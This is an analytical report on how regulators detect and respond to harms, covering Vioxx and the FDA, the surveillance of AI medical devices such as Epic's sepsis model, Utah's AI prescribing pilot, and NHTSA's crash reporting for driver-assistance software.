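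The Kaiser study covered 1.39 million patients, of whom 26,748 had taken Vioxx and 40,405 had taken its main competitor, Celebrex, according to KFF Health News' *FDA Silenced Expert on Safety Warnings for Vioxx, Sen. Grassley Says*. The researchers compared people who had a heart attack or sudden cardiac death with similar members who did not, and checked which painkillers each had been taking. In results ready in August 2004, they estimated that the risk was 3.7 times as high on high doses of Vioxx as on Celebrex, and 1.5 times as high on low doses. The published version, *Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death* (Graham, Campen and colleagues, 2005), also found no sign that naproxen protected the heart.

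Graham told senators that managers had pressed him to change his conclusion that nobody should use the high dose, and had threatened to stop him from presenting the work at a conference. Kweder said that colleagues had raised ordinary scientific questions about the study's design, and that Graham had revised the conclusion voluntarily. But Graham also quoted an email in which the head of the Office of New Drugs suggested changing the conclusion because the agency was "not contemplating" a warning against the high dose, which is a policy reason rather than a statistical one. That same month, the FDA approved Vioxx for children with rheumatoid arthritis.

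A few weeks later, Merck withdrew Vioxx because of its own research. In a trial called APPROVe, it had been testing whether the drug could prevent colon polyps in 2,587 patients (HealthDay's *Stroke and Heart Attack Risk of Vioxx Confirmed*). This time the trial included a placebo group, and patients on Vioxx had about twice as many heart attacks and strokes as those on placebo, with the difference starting at 18 months. Merck told the FDA of its decision on 28 September and withdrew the drug two days later. Its president said the company had acted within four days of learning the results, News On 6 reported.

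Kweder credited the withdrawal to the FDA's "vigilance" in requiring long-term trials. But by her own account, Merck ran these trials to explore new uses for the drug, and the FDA contributed by insisting on careful monitoring of heart problems. If Merck had not hoped to sell Vioxx as a treatment for polyps, the decisive evidence might have taken much longer to appear.

### How many people Vioxx harmed

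Graham estimated that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 139,000 extra heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States, and that 30 to 40 per cent of these people had probably died. Graham and colleagues published almost the same range. Nobody counted these cases. The method is to take the number of patient-years at each dose and multiply it by the background rate of heart disease and by the extra relative risk:

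excess cases = patient-years × background rate × (relative risk − 1)

The range is based on the risks in Merck's trials, VIGOR for the high dose and APPROVe for the ordinary dose. It therefore depends on the assumptions that ordinary patients reacted as trial patients did and that naproxen had no effect on the heart. It also depends on the assumption that people who took Vioxx for a few weeks ran a share of the risk, although the difference in APPROVe appeared only after 18 months of treatment.

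An earlier estimate based on the Kaiser results was much lower, at nearly 28,000, and Graham called it extremely conservative. The trials' higher relative risks explain only part of the gap. At ordinary doses, the extra risk roughly doubles, from 0.5 to about 1, but the estimate more than triples, so the larger range is probably also based on users who were already more prone to heart attacks. The true number is quite uncertain, but even the lowest estimate is far above what most drug withdrawals involve.

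### Where the time went

Vioxx was on sale for 64 months. The delay falls unevenly across the five steps from harm to remedy.

| Step | What held it up | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|
| The harm leaves a record | Hospitals recorded heart attacks, but nothing linked them to Vioxx until VIGOR | 18 months, to November 2000 |
| The record reaches the regulator | Little, because Merck had to report its trial results | Short |
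| The regulator has authority | The FDA could withdraw a drug but had to negotiate most label changes | Part of the 17 months to April 2002 |
| The regulator understands | Officials treated the naproxen explanation as a serious possibility | Much of the 46 months from November 2000 |
| The regulator acts | Managers thought the 2002 label was enough | 29 months from the new label, ended by Merck |

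Strictly speaking, the enforcement lag never ended, because the FDA never ordered Merck to stop selling Vioxx. The longest delay came after the agency had the evidence, as also happened with Silicon Valley Bank. However, the drug reviewers faced a harder scientific question than the examiners who looked at the bank's bonds.

Graham blamed the standard of proof. Before approving a drug, the FDA wants strong statistical evidence that it works, conventionally at the 95 per cent level, which protects patients from useless medicines. Graham said that officials then demanded the same certainty before they would accept that a drug on the market was dangerous. He described the statistics loosely, since a result that passes this test does not have a 95 per cent chance of being true. But he was right that applying the same threshold to evidence of harm after approval protects the drug instead of patients.

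### Deadlines paid for by industry

Until 1992 the FDA had no time limit for reviewing a new drug. That year Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act. Drug companies pay fees under the Act, and the agency promises to decide most applications within a target time. The targets became six months for priority drugs and, from 1997, ten months for most others. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. By 2008 the fees covered about half of the $680 million the agency spent reviewing new drugs.

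Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, showed how strongly the deadlines affected reviewers. For 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008, they calculated the chance, in each month of a review, that the FDA would approve a drug it had not yet approved. For priority drugs under the new law, this chance peaked around the deadline, a pattern absent before 1992. It was about eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth, and by the eighth month, after the deadline had passed, it had fallen to about a twelfth of its sixth-month level.

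Whether the rush did any harm is more disputed. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, reported that 14 per cent of drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were later withdrawn or given a new "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind, compared with 3 per cent of other drugs. The FDA replied that it could not reproduce these numbers. According to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*, a deputy director of the agency's drug centre added that the vast majority of approvals came at or just before the deadline anyway.

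Carpenter admitted missing four or five black box warnings, but said that the FDA's records had omitted many as well. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures as 15 per cent of 88 drugs approved near the deadline and 5 per cent of 226 others. That is about 13 drugs against 11, so reclassifying a few drugs could change the result substantially. The 88 drugs are only 28 per cent of the sample, not a vast majority, which suggests that the two sides were not counting the same thing.

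The later paper by Carpenter and colleagues extended the sample to drugs approved up to 2007 and adjusted for the disease, the year and the drug's novelty. The odds of a new black box warning were 3.3 times as high for drugs approved just before the deadline as for the comparison group, and the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.9 times as high. The comparison group includes drugs approved after the deadline, many of which should be difficult cases, so the difference probably doesn't arise just because reviewers leave difficult drugs until last. The researchers suggested that the deadline cuts short the final discussions about labels and risks.

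CTV News, reporting on the 2008 study, said Vioxx was one of the drugs approved just before a deadline. Vioxx is a weak example of the problem, because another month of review would not have produced the missing long-term data. In the same report, Janet Woodcock, then the FDA's drug chief, said the agency would not approve a drug if it was not ready.

Downing and colleagues (2017), in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, reached a similar result by another method. They followed 222 drugs approved from 2001 to 2010, and 32 per cent later had a withdrawal, a new boxed warning or an FDA safety communication. The first event came a median of 4.2 years after approval. Drugs approved near a deadline had about 1.9 times as many events as others. But drugs reviewed in less than 200 days had fewer than half as many as the rest, so speed alone does not seem to be the cause. Perhaps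 drugs with the clearest evidence can be reviewed quickly and safely, while reviewers rush the doubtful ones to meet the deadline.

A safety event, such as a new warning, may mean that reviewers missed something or that surveillance worked. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* found safety actions for 36 of 52 cancer drugs that the FDA had approved early, on limited evidence, between 2011 and 2020. Only two of the 52 left the market for safety reasons. For a patient with advanced cancer, getting a drug early with an incomplete label may well be better than getting it later with a full one.

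### Reputation or capture

Graham told senators that the FDA's drug centre saw the industry as its client, which sounds like capture. Companies pay much of the cost of reviews, the FDA consults them on the targets, and many reviewers go to work for them. Bien and Prasad (2016), in *Future jobs of FDA's haematology-oncology reviewers*, traced reviewers of cancer and blood drugs who worked at the agency between 2001 and 2010. Of the 26 who had left, 15 later worked or consulted for the industry. As with bank examiners, these moves do not show that reviewers were lenient in the hope of a job, and the study did not test for this. Outside influence on the FDA's decisions remains hard to measure, according to RAPS's *Study highlights difficulty of measuring non-clinical factors* (August 2026).

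Daniel Carpenter, who helped write the strict test for capture, offers a different explanation in *Reputation and Power* (2010). He argues that the FDA's authority rests on its reputation among doctors, politicians, patients and companies, and that officials act to protect that reputation. Before approval, this makes them cautious, because a dangerous drug has visible victims and the agency would be known to have approved it. After approval, the same motive can make them slow to act, because a strong warning or a withdrawal may look like an admission of error.

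Much of the Vioxx story fits this explanation better. Graham's main complaint was that the office that had approved a drug also decided what to do about its dangers, while the safety office had no power and had to persuade the people whose judgement it was questioning. This structural conflict would exist even if no company lobbied the agency. Graham also said that he had recommended the withdrawal of 12 drugs during his career and that only two were still on the market. A thoroughly captured agency would be unlikely to have allowed the other ten to be withdrawn.

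Merck promoted the naproxen explanation and had a lot of money at stake. Carpenter and Moss's test also requires evidence that the company's efforts, rather than honest doubt or institutional pride, kept the FDA from acting, and neither official's testimony establishes that. It is also unclear whether the user fees meet the test. The industry wanted faster reviews, but so did organised patients, and Carpenter and colleagues argued that the review deadlines may have hurt both groups when drugs later had safety problems.

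Replacing the fees with public money might help if the problem is dependence on industry, but it would do little if the problem is that officials defend their own decisions. In that case, a safety office with independent powers would be more useful.

### The people who die waiting

Delays in approving drugs also cause deaths. These are even harder to detect than the heart attacks, because nobody files a report when a patient dies of a disease that a drug still under review might have treated. An agency that hears mostly about harm from approved drugs will tend to be too cautious.

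In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman made the classic case against a 1962 law that required companies to prove new drugs were effective as well as safe. He compared the number of new drugs with what earlier trends predicted and found that the law had cut it by more than half. He saw little sign that the remaining drugs were better, and estimated that the net loss to patients was equivalent to a 5 to 10 per cent tax on medicines. His claim that ineffective drugs had been a minor problem now looks weak, because the FDA reviewed products approved before 1962 and judged 1,051 of 3,443 ineffective.

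Philipson and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, applied the same reasoning to the user fees. They estimated that faster access to drugs had saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. As an extreme upper bound on the harm, they put the loss from drugs later withdrawn at about 56,000 years.

That bound is hard to reconcile with Graham's figures. If 30 per cent of 88,000 people died, losing an average of just over two years of life each, Vioxx alone would exceed it. But the fees account for only some of that loss, since a slower FDA would very probably have approved Vioxx too. The benefits seem likely to exceed the harm unless Graham's upper estimates are right and haste caused most of it. Vioxx is a better argument for monitoring drugs closely after approval than for approving them slowly.

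### The 2007 reforms and Sentinel

Congress took roughly that view in the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007. The act allowed the FDA to require safety studies after approval, order label changes and impose special conditions on risky drugs, with fines for companies that refuse. These powers address the weak authority that delayed the change to Vioxx's label. The act also required the agency to build a system that would search health records for signs of harm without waiting for reports.

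The result was Sentinel, which began as a pilot in 2009 and became a full system in 2016. Insurers and health organisations keep their own records in a common format. When the FDA has a question, each runs the same program on its data and returns summary results, so patients' files stay where they are. Researchers can then compare heart attack rates between people taking one drug and people taking another. Sentinel supplies the number of users and the background rate in the formula above, and it no longer matters much whether a doctor suspected the drug.

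The FDA's Sentinel system has found at least one harm that a very large trial missed. Yih and colleagues (2014), in *Intussusception Risk after Rotavirus Vaccination in U.S. Infants*, used the system's pilot to study RotaTeq, a vaccine against a stomach virus. They found about 1.5 extra cases of a dangerous bowel blockage per 100,000 infants given a first dose. The trial before approval had enrolled about 70,000 infants and vaccinated half of them, so at that rate it would have produced only about half an extra case. The FDA changed the label, and doctors kept using the vaccine because its benefits were much larger than the risk.

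Sentinel can also help show that a suspected safety problem is a false alarm. After the blood thinner dabigatran went on sale in 2010, the FDA received many reports of serious bleeding. Southworth, Reichman and Unger (2013), in *Dabigatran and Postmarketing Reports of Bleeding*, used insurance records to show that patients on the older drug, warfarin, bled at least as often. Doctors had probably been more likely to report bleeding in patients on dabigatran because the drug was new.

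A Sentinel finding of no added risk can be wrong. Toh and colleagues (2016) used Sentinel to study saxagliptin, a diabetes drug, and found no increase in hospital stays for heart failure. A large randomised trial had found an increase of about 27 per cent, and the FDA added a warning. Doctors choose drugs partly by how ill patients are, and insurance records leave out much of that information. Sentinel would probably have detected the risk from Vioxx sooner, but the same officials would still have had to decide whether to trust the finding.

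The FDA can require further studies after approval, but companies may not finish them. Hilzenrath (2026), in *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years*, found many such studies behind schedule or overdue. In 2021, for example, the FDA approved Tavneos, a drug for rare autoimmune diseases, although some of its own experts had objected that the safety data were limited. It required a further study of 300 patients, but by the autumn of 2025 the manufacturer had enrolled only 21. By then the FDA had identified dozens of cases of liver damage that the drug had possibly or probably caused. In April 2026 the agency proposed to withdraw its approval.

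### Staff losses in 2025 and 2026

The FDA lost many staff in 2025 through layoffs, buyouts and early retirement. Its drug centre had five directors between the last month of the Biden administration and the end of 2025 (Eglovitch 2026, *CDER approved 46 novel drugs in 2025, half for rare diseases*). In November 2026 the agency still had more than 1,000 open jobs (Bilodeau 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). It has had no full-time commissioner since Marty Makary left in May, and the White House has withdrawn its nominee for the post (Gardner 2026, *The week in charts*, 4 December).

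Drug reviews have slowed less than one might expect. The drug centre approved 46 new drugs in 2025, compared with 50 the year before, and a senior official said that it had met its review goals 96 per cent of the time. But missed deadlines rose to 11 per cent in the third quarter from an average of 4 per cent, according to an investment bank's analysis in Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA drug delays rise in Q3*. Makary had also started a pilot programme to review selected drugs in a month or two. Liu (2026) reported in November, in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*, that the FDA had quietly shelved it.

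These figures mostly measure how fast the FDA decides on applications. FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* for 2025 notes that the user-fee goals do not cover the monitoring of drugs already on sale. A manager who is short of people therefore has a stronger reason to keep staff on reviews than on surveillance, because a missed deadline appears in a report to Congress, while a missed harm may not appear anywhere for years.

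## AI medical devices at the US Food and Drug Administration

The FDA's list of authorised AI medical devices had 950 entries in August 2024. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026) put the number at 1,357, 78 per cent of them in radiology. Yesil (2026), in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*, put it at more than 1,600 by December. The FDA centre that reviews devices is separate from the one that reviews drugs and asks for much less evidence. Most AI devices go on sale without a new trial in patients.

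### Clearance by resemblance

The maker of a high-risk device, such as a pacemaker, needs premarket approval, which usually requires clinical trials. The maker of a new kind of device with lower risk can use the De Novo route, which requires showing that the product is safe and effective without relying on comparison to an existing device. Nearly all AI devices instead take the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer argues that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already lawfully on sale, called the predicate. Both must have the same intended use. If the technology differs, the manufacturer must also show that the new product is as safe and effective as the predicate and that the differences raise no new kind of safety question. If the FDA agrees, it "clears" the product, which is a weaker finding than approval.

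The evidence for software that reads scans is often a test on stored images with known diagnoses. Such a test is cheap and can measure accuracy well on the images it includes, but it can't show how radiologists will use the software on a busy day or whether their patients do better. Tinglong Dai, a professor at Johns Hopkins who studies these devices, told MedTech Dive that clinical studies are "not required, and so people don't do it".

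There is a reasonable case for the 510(k) route, because a company that slightly improves a program for measuring the heart on ultrasound images shouldn't have to run a two-year trial first, and patients would be worse off if it did. But small differences between devices can add up over many generations. Suppose that an original device finds 90 per cent of tumours and that each successor finds 2 percentage points fewer than its own predicate, a gap too small for a modest test to detect. The fifth successor finds only 80 per cent, even though every clearance looked sound. If nobody tested the original on patients, its successors lack that evidence too. In 2023 the FDA drafted guidance on choosing predicates and on when a 510(k) application needs clinical data, but it had finalised neither document when MedTech Dive reported on them two years later.

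### What the recall studies found

Researchers usually count recalls to judge whether clearance lets bad devices through. In a recall, a firm removes or corrects a product that the FDA considers to be in violation of the law. For software, the correction may only be an update. In *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*, Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025) explain that firms start nearly all recalls themselves and the FDA rarely has to order one. They found that software problems caused 46 per cent of recalls of AI devices, compared with 9 per cent of recalls of other 510(k) devices.

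*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched the 950 AI-enabled devices on the FDA's list with the agency's recall database. Firms had recalled 60 of them, or 6.3 per cent, in 182 events. Wrong diagnoses or measurements accounted for 109 of the events. About 43 per cent of the events came within a year of clearance, roughly double the share for all 510(k) devices. When the study ended, 108 of the 182 events remained unresolved.

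The 43 per cent figure may mislead, because many of the devices were too new to have had later recalls and a device with several recalls is counted several times. The survival analysis avoids both problems by following each device only to its first recall and allowing for short follow-up. By that measure, 3.4 per cent of devices had a recall in their first year, another 3.1 per cent in the next two years and 1.7 per cent in the two after that. The yearly risk therefore fell from 3.4 per cent to about 1.6 and then to about 0.9, so recalls do cluster early. One would expect this pattern if some devices fail as soon as they are used on ordinary patients.

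Lee and colleagues also found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation as for devices with some, after adjusting for medical specialty, type of company and period of clearance. They counted tests on existing data as validation, so the result provides little evidence about the value of full clinical trials.

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, looked at a slightly earlier list of 903 devices, 43 of which firms had recalled. They also searched for safety reports in the FDA's database and for safety notices published by manufacturers in 18 European countries.

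| Group of devices | Number | Share recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical performance study reported | 505 | 2.6% |
| No such study | 218 | 7.8% |
| Information on studies missing | 180 | 7.2% |
| Software alone | 664 | 2.1% |
| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 12.1% |
| No safety report in either source | 826 | 2.7% |
| Safety reports in both sources | 16 | 50.0% |

The simple comparison is consistent with Lee and colleagues' finding, since devices without a study had three times the recall rate of devices with one. But the difference shrank a lot once Ren and colleagues put more than 30 variables into one model. For a typical device with no safety reports, the model estimated the chance of a recall within a year at 3.7 per cent with a clinical study and 4.9 per cent without. Missing information on studies raised the hazard, meaning the rate of recall at any given moment, by a factor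 of 1.39, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.84 to 3.52, which includes 1 (no effect). Part of the shrinkage comes from the statistical method, which deliberately pulls weak effects towards zero when there are few events, and there were only 43 recalls. The link between missing evidence and recalls is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

The last row of the table shows that half of the devices with reports in both sources were recalled. This is weaker evidence that surveillance works than it seems, because the European notices announce a manufacturer's corrective action, so a notice and an American recall may be the same event. Ren and colleagues also did not require that a report come before the recall. The row above is more informative, because it shows that 22 of the 43 recalled devices had no matching report in either source, and so were recalled without any public warning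 of this kind.

### Detection as well as danger

A device is recalled only if it has a fault, somebody finds the fault, and the firm decides to act on it, so a low recall rate can mean safe devices or poor detection. If two programs each misread one scan in 10,000, the one that hospitals run on 500,000 scans will make about 50 errors and has a fair chance of being recalled. The one they run on 5,000 scans will probably make none, so its record will look clean despite the same error rate.

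This may explain the largest effect in Lee and colleagues' study. Publicly traded companies made 53 per cent of the devices but had 92 per cent of the recalls, and their odds of a recall were 5.9 times as high. The researchers suggest that investors may press these companies to launch devices too soon. But large companies also have more customers who might notice a fault, and probably bigger compliance departments to handle it. The study's data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

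Devices with much stronger evidence behind them do not have fewer recalls. *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* (Craven, 2026) describes a study led by Maryam Mooghali of Yale, which covered 193 high-risk therapeutic devices that went through full premarket approval between 2014 and 2023. These were not specifically AI devices, and most were implants. Just over 35 per cent had a serious recall, a median of 2.6 years after approval, whereas the main trials had typically followed patients for six to nine months. Implants are far more dangerous than most scan-reading software, which explains much of the gap in recall rates with AI devices, and an implant that fails is also hard to overlook.

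Few features of the devices or their trials predicted which devices would be recalled. One that did was a requirement to run a further study after approval. Of the devices with this requirement, 40 per cent had serious recalls, compared with 23 per cent of the others. This is presumably because the FDA requires these studies when it has doubts about a device, and because the studies reveal faults that would otherwise go unnoticed. Mooghali and colleagues concluded that evidence from before approval is not enough to predict safety, and that surveillance after approval has to be strong. For AI devices, the main tool for this surveillance is a database better suited to physical devices, such as stents and hip implants, than to software.

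### Why the MAUDE database suits AI badly

Manufacturers, importers and hospitals must tell the FDA about deaths and serious injuries involving medical devices, and about malfunctions that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if they happened again. The FDA publishes these reports in its Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience database, or MAUDE. The reports depend on somebody suspecting the device, as did the drug reports that failed to reveal the heart attacks from Vioxx.

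*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined the MAUDE reports on 823 AI devices cleared from 2010 to 2023. There were only 943 reports, and fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98 per cent of them. The two devices with the most reports were a machine that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor that works with a phone app. Most AI devices read medical images, so either image-reading software almost never causes serious problems or those problems are not recorded in MAUDE.

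The reports that did arrive lacked basic information. None gave the location of the event, 73 per cent did not indicate whether the reporter was a health professional, and 32 per cent had no date. Each of these gaps was more common than in reports on medical devices in general. The database recorded two deaths, both among users of the glucose monitor, but according to the reports, either the device had not been involved or nothing suggested it had. Many of the monitor's 275 reports described users' mistakes, such as using an expired test strip. By contrast, a system for monitoring patients' heartbeats remotely had only two reports, but in both cases it had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people.

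Better form-filling would fix some of this, but it would still be hard to tell a software error from a human one. Suppose a program overlooks a tumour on a chest scan and the radiologist, who makes the final decision, overlooks it too. The patient's file contains the radiologist's report. If the tumour is found a year later, the hospital has a missed diagnosis and perhaps a malpractice claim, but nobody has an obvious reason to file a report about the software. A human error can also look like a software error. In 2019 a hospital patient received a negative result from HeartFlow, a service that assesses the heart's arteries, and later turned out to need urgent treatment. HeartFlow reported an injury, then investigated and attributed the error to one of the analysts who work with the software. It found no fault in the software itself.

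Some failures can also be detected only across many patients. Babic and colleagues give the example of a program that estimates an 80 per cent chance that a patient has a disease. If the patient is healthy, that case alone cannot show whether the program malfunctioned, because the estimate left a 20 per cent chance of that outcome. But if the program gives the same estimate for 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, its estimates are far too high. MAUDE does not reveal this pattern because it collects events one patient at a time.

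Performance can also decline while the software stays exactly the same. Let *x* be what the program knows about a patient and *y* the true diagnosis. Under covariate shift the mix of patients, *P*(*x*), changes. Under concept drift the link between the data and the diagnosis, *P*(*y* | *x*), changes, for example because doctors start treating a disease earlier. Take an invented program that is right for 95 per cent of patients under 50 and 80 per cent of older ones. In a hospital where 80 per cent of patients are under 50, its accuracy is

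0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.92

In a hospital where only 30 per cent are, it is

0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.80 = 0.845

The second hospital gets nearly twice as many wrong answers, but no component has broken and no individual error is unusual. MAUDE has no field for this kind of change, and it is not a reportable event under the law. The database also lacks exposure data, such as how often hospitals use each product.

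Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers report significant changes in a device's training data or conditions of use to the FDA every quarter, and check for unstable results. This would help with changes the manufacturer knows about. But a hospital's mix of patients can change without the manufacturer noticing, and the hospital is better placed to detect that change.

### The Epic sepsis model

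A hospital detected such a failure in one of the most widely used prediction programs in American medicine, which had never gone through device review. Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, offered its customers a model that repeatedly calculated each patient's risk of sepsis from the record and could alert staff. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which a few hours' delay can matter. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model. Epic had tested it internally, but there was little independent evidence of how well it worked.

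Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. A common measure of such a model is the probability that it ranks a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, where guessing would score 0.5. Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63. At the alert threshold they studied, the model flagged 18 per cent of all stays and still missed two-thirds of the 2,552 sepsis cases. About one alert in eight was correct. An alarm is meant to catch patients whom doctors have failed to treat promptly, and the model correctly flagged only 183 of them.

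Epic objected that hospitals are supposed to adjust the model to their own patients before using it. In 2022 it released a revised version, as STAT, a health news site, reported in *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*. The company now recommended training the model on each hospital's own data, used a more standard definition of sepsis, and made the model depend less on doctors' orders for antibiotics. Relying on those orders was a flaw because a doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran and colleagues, 2024) later showed how much this kind of flaw matters. The original model scored 0.87 on predictions from the whole hospital stay, but 0.62 on those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It did about as well as guessing on predictions made before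 doctors had begun to act on their own suspicions.

In a small randomised trial of the original model at an emergency department in Cleveland, patients got antibiotics sooner when staff and pharmacists could see the model's warnings. This supports Epic's argument that much depends on how a hospital uses the model, but it also means that a single test before sale would not have settled whether the model was useful.

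Oversight of the sepsis model failed at the first two of the five steps from harm to remedy. Hospitals had the data to measure the model's accuracy, but most had not done so, and they had no duty to report anything to the FDA. The correction came from university researchers and the embarrassment their paper caused. A device review that required testing at outside hospitals would probably have exposed the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's. MAUDE probably would not have, because a case the model missed looks like sepsis that the staff caught late.

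### Which decision-support software is exempt

Epic could sell its model without review partly because the boundary of the FDA's authority was unclear. In 2016 Congress removed some decision-support software from the legal definition of a device. The FDA has since published several interpretations, the latest of which is FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January to replace a version from earlier that month. Software is exempt only if it meets all four of these conditions:

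1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and sensors.
2. It works with medical information of the kind doctors normally discuss, such as a diagnosis or a single blood test result.
3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional, and does not replace or direct that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for the recommendation independently, so that he or she need not rely mainly on the software.

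The FDA still reads the third condition to mean that software must offer several options. But it now says it will not enforce the device rules when only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other conditions.

| The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | The FDA still regulates |
|---|---|
| Predicts future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts heart trouble in the next 24 hours |
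| Recommends an antibiotic from symptoms and history | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |
| Summarises a radiologist's findings and suggests a diagnosis | Analyses the image itself |
| Estimates the risk of death in the year after a lung transplant | Predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide urgent care |

Lawyers disagree slightly about how much has changed. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) describes major changes to the third condition and notes that the FDA has not defined "clinically appropriate". Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports no fundamental deregulation, because most of the older policy remains in place. Under the new guidance, a program that detects sepsis and raises an alarm is still a device, since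 staff have too little time to check its reasoning. Software that advises patients directly also remains a device, but whether this covers general chatbots that people use for therapy is a separate question. The guidance is not binding and does not by itself take anything off the market.

The exemption depends heavily on the fourth condition, that a doctor can check the advice. The FDA says in its guidance that automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestion too readily, grows worse under time pressure. That is a good reason to keep urgent alarms under FDA review, but a tired doctor may also accept a plausible antibiotic recommendation without checking it when nothing is urgent. A company can decide that its product is exempt without applying to the FDA, and the duty to report malfunctions applies only to devices. If exempt software gives bad advice, the error will probably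 again be recorded as a doctor's mistake.

### Watching devices in hospitals

The FDA has begun to look for better information on the devices it does regulate. It has hired ECRI, a nonprofit that studies patient safety, to track how AI devices perform in hospitals, as ECRI (2026) announced on 3 December. ECRI plans to work with a group of hospitals, analyse more than 12 months of data from devices in use, and publish dashboards. Recruitment runs until March 2027, according to Yesil, so results will not come soon. In a discussion paper from August 2026, the FDA also asks for views on how to monitor devices built on generative AI, which produces text or images.

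ECRI's project could supply data that MAUDE lacks, much as the Sentinel system did for drugs, because hospitals know how often they use a program and can compare its answers with what later happened to the patients. But the hospitals that agree to share this data are likely to be the ones that already check their software carefully. A program may do worse in a small hospital with nobody to check it, and the project could miss this.

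ECRI has separately opened its own problem-reporting network to AI errors, Taylor reported in August in *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors* (2026). In a November talk covered by Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, said reports had started to arrive and questioned how much protection a nominal human check provides. A hospital can require a clinician to look at every X-ray that AI has read, but unless it audits those checks, it does not know how many serious errors they catch.

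### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah is trying a different arrangement, in which physicians check an AI system's prescriptions less closely as it treats more patients. A state-approved pilot began on 5 October 2026 that lets an AI system from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). The system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, physicians review the decisions afterwards, and after that they check a weekly sample.

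This design addresses several weaknesses of the 510(k) route and MAUDE. Physicians review the system's decisions whether or not anyone complains, so they can record a mistake before it does harm. They also know how many decisions they have reviewed, so they can calculate an error rate. By the same rule that applies to drug trials, if they find no serious mistakes among the first 100 patients, the true rate is probably below 3 per cent, and if they find none among the first 500, it is probably below 0.6 per cent.

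The protection is weaker after that. If the system began making serious mistakes in 1 per cent of cases, perhaps after an update, and a physician checked 20 prescriptions a week (an invented number), the chance that those prescriptions would include at least one mistake would be 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 per cent, in a given week and about 55 per cent over four weeks. The physician must also recognise the mistake, and may become less attentive after hundreds of sensible prescriptions. A review of prescriptions also doesn't show what happened to the patients, so it could miss a harm that appears only with use. Slow discovery would probably do little damage with acne creams, but much more with a medicine like Vioxx, for which a physician could have approved every prescription as correct by the standards of the time.

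## Tesla's driver assistance and Cruise's robotaxis

A company can sell a new car in the United States without a regulator's permission. It certifies for itself that the car meets the federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has to find any defects once the cars are on the road. The standards cover things like brakes, lights and airbags, but not how well software drives.

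Tesla told NHTSA that it had itself certified the Cybercab, a taxi with no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. The company put a small number of the cars into commercial use in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026. The agency opened an audit of the certification the same day (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). Among other things, the auditors want to know how far Tesla relied on its own judgment that some federal safety standards do not apply to such a car.

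Most cars with driving software still need a driver. Engineers grade the software from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, it can steer and control speed together, but the driver must watch the road at all times. Tesla's Autopilot and its more capable Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, are both Level 2 systems. From Level 3 up, the software does all the driving, at least in some conditions. A robotaxi with nobody at the wheel is usually Level 4.

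### The Standing General Order

Before 2021, NHTSA had few reliable ways to learn promptly of crashes involving driver-assistance or self-driving software. On 29 June that year it issued *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021), which requires named companies to report these crashes. It served the order on 108 carmakers, technology firms and ride-hailing companies, according to Inside Global Tech (2021), and gave them 24 hours to report the most serious crashes.

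A company must report a serious crash if the software was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before it, whatever the cause. These reports therefore don't depend on anyone suspecting the software, unlike the reports that hospitals and manufacturers file on medical devices. The 30-second window also covers crashes in which the software hands control back to the driver moments before impact.

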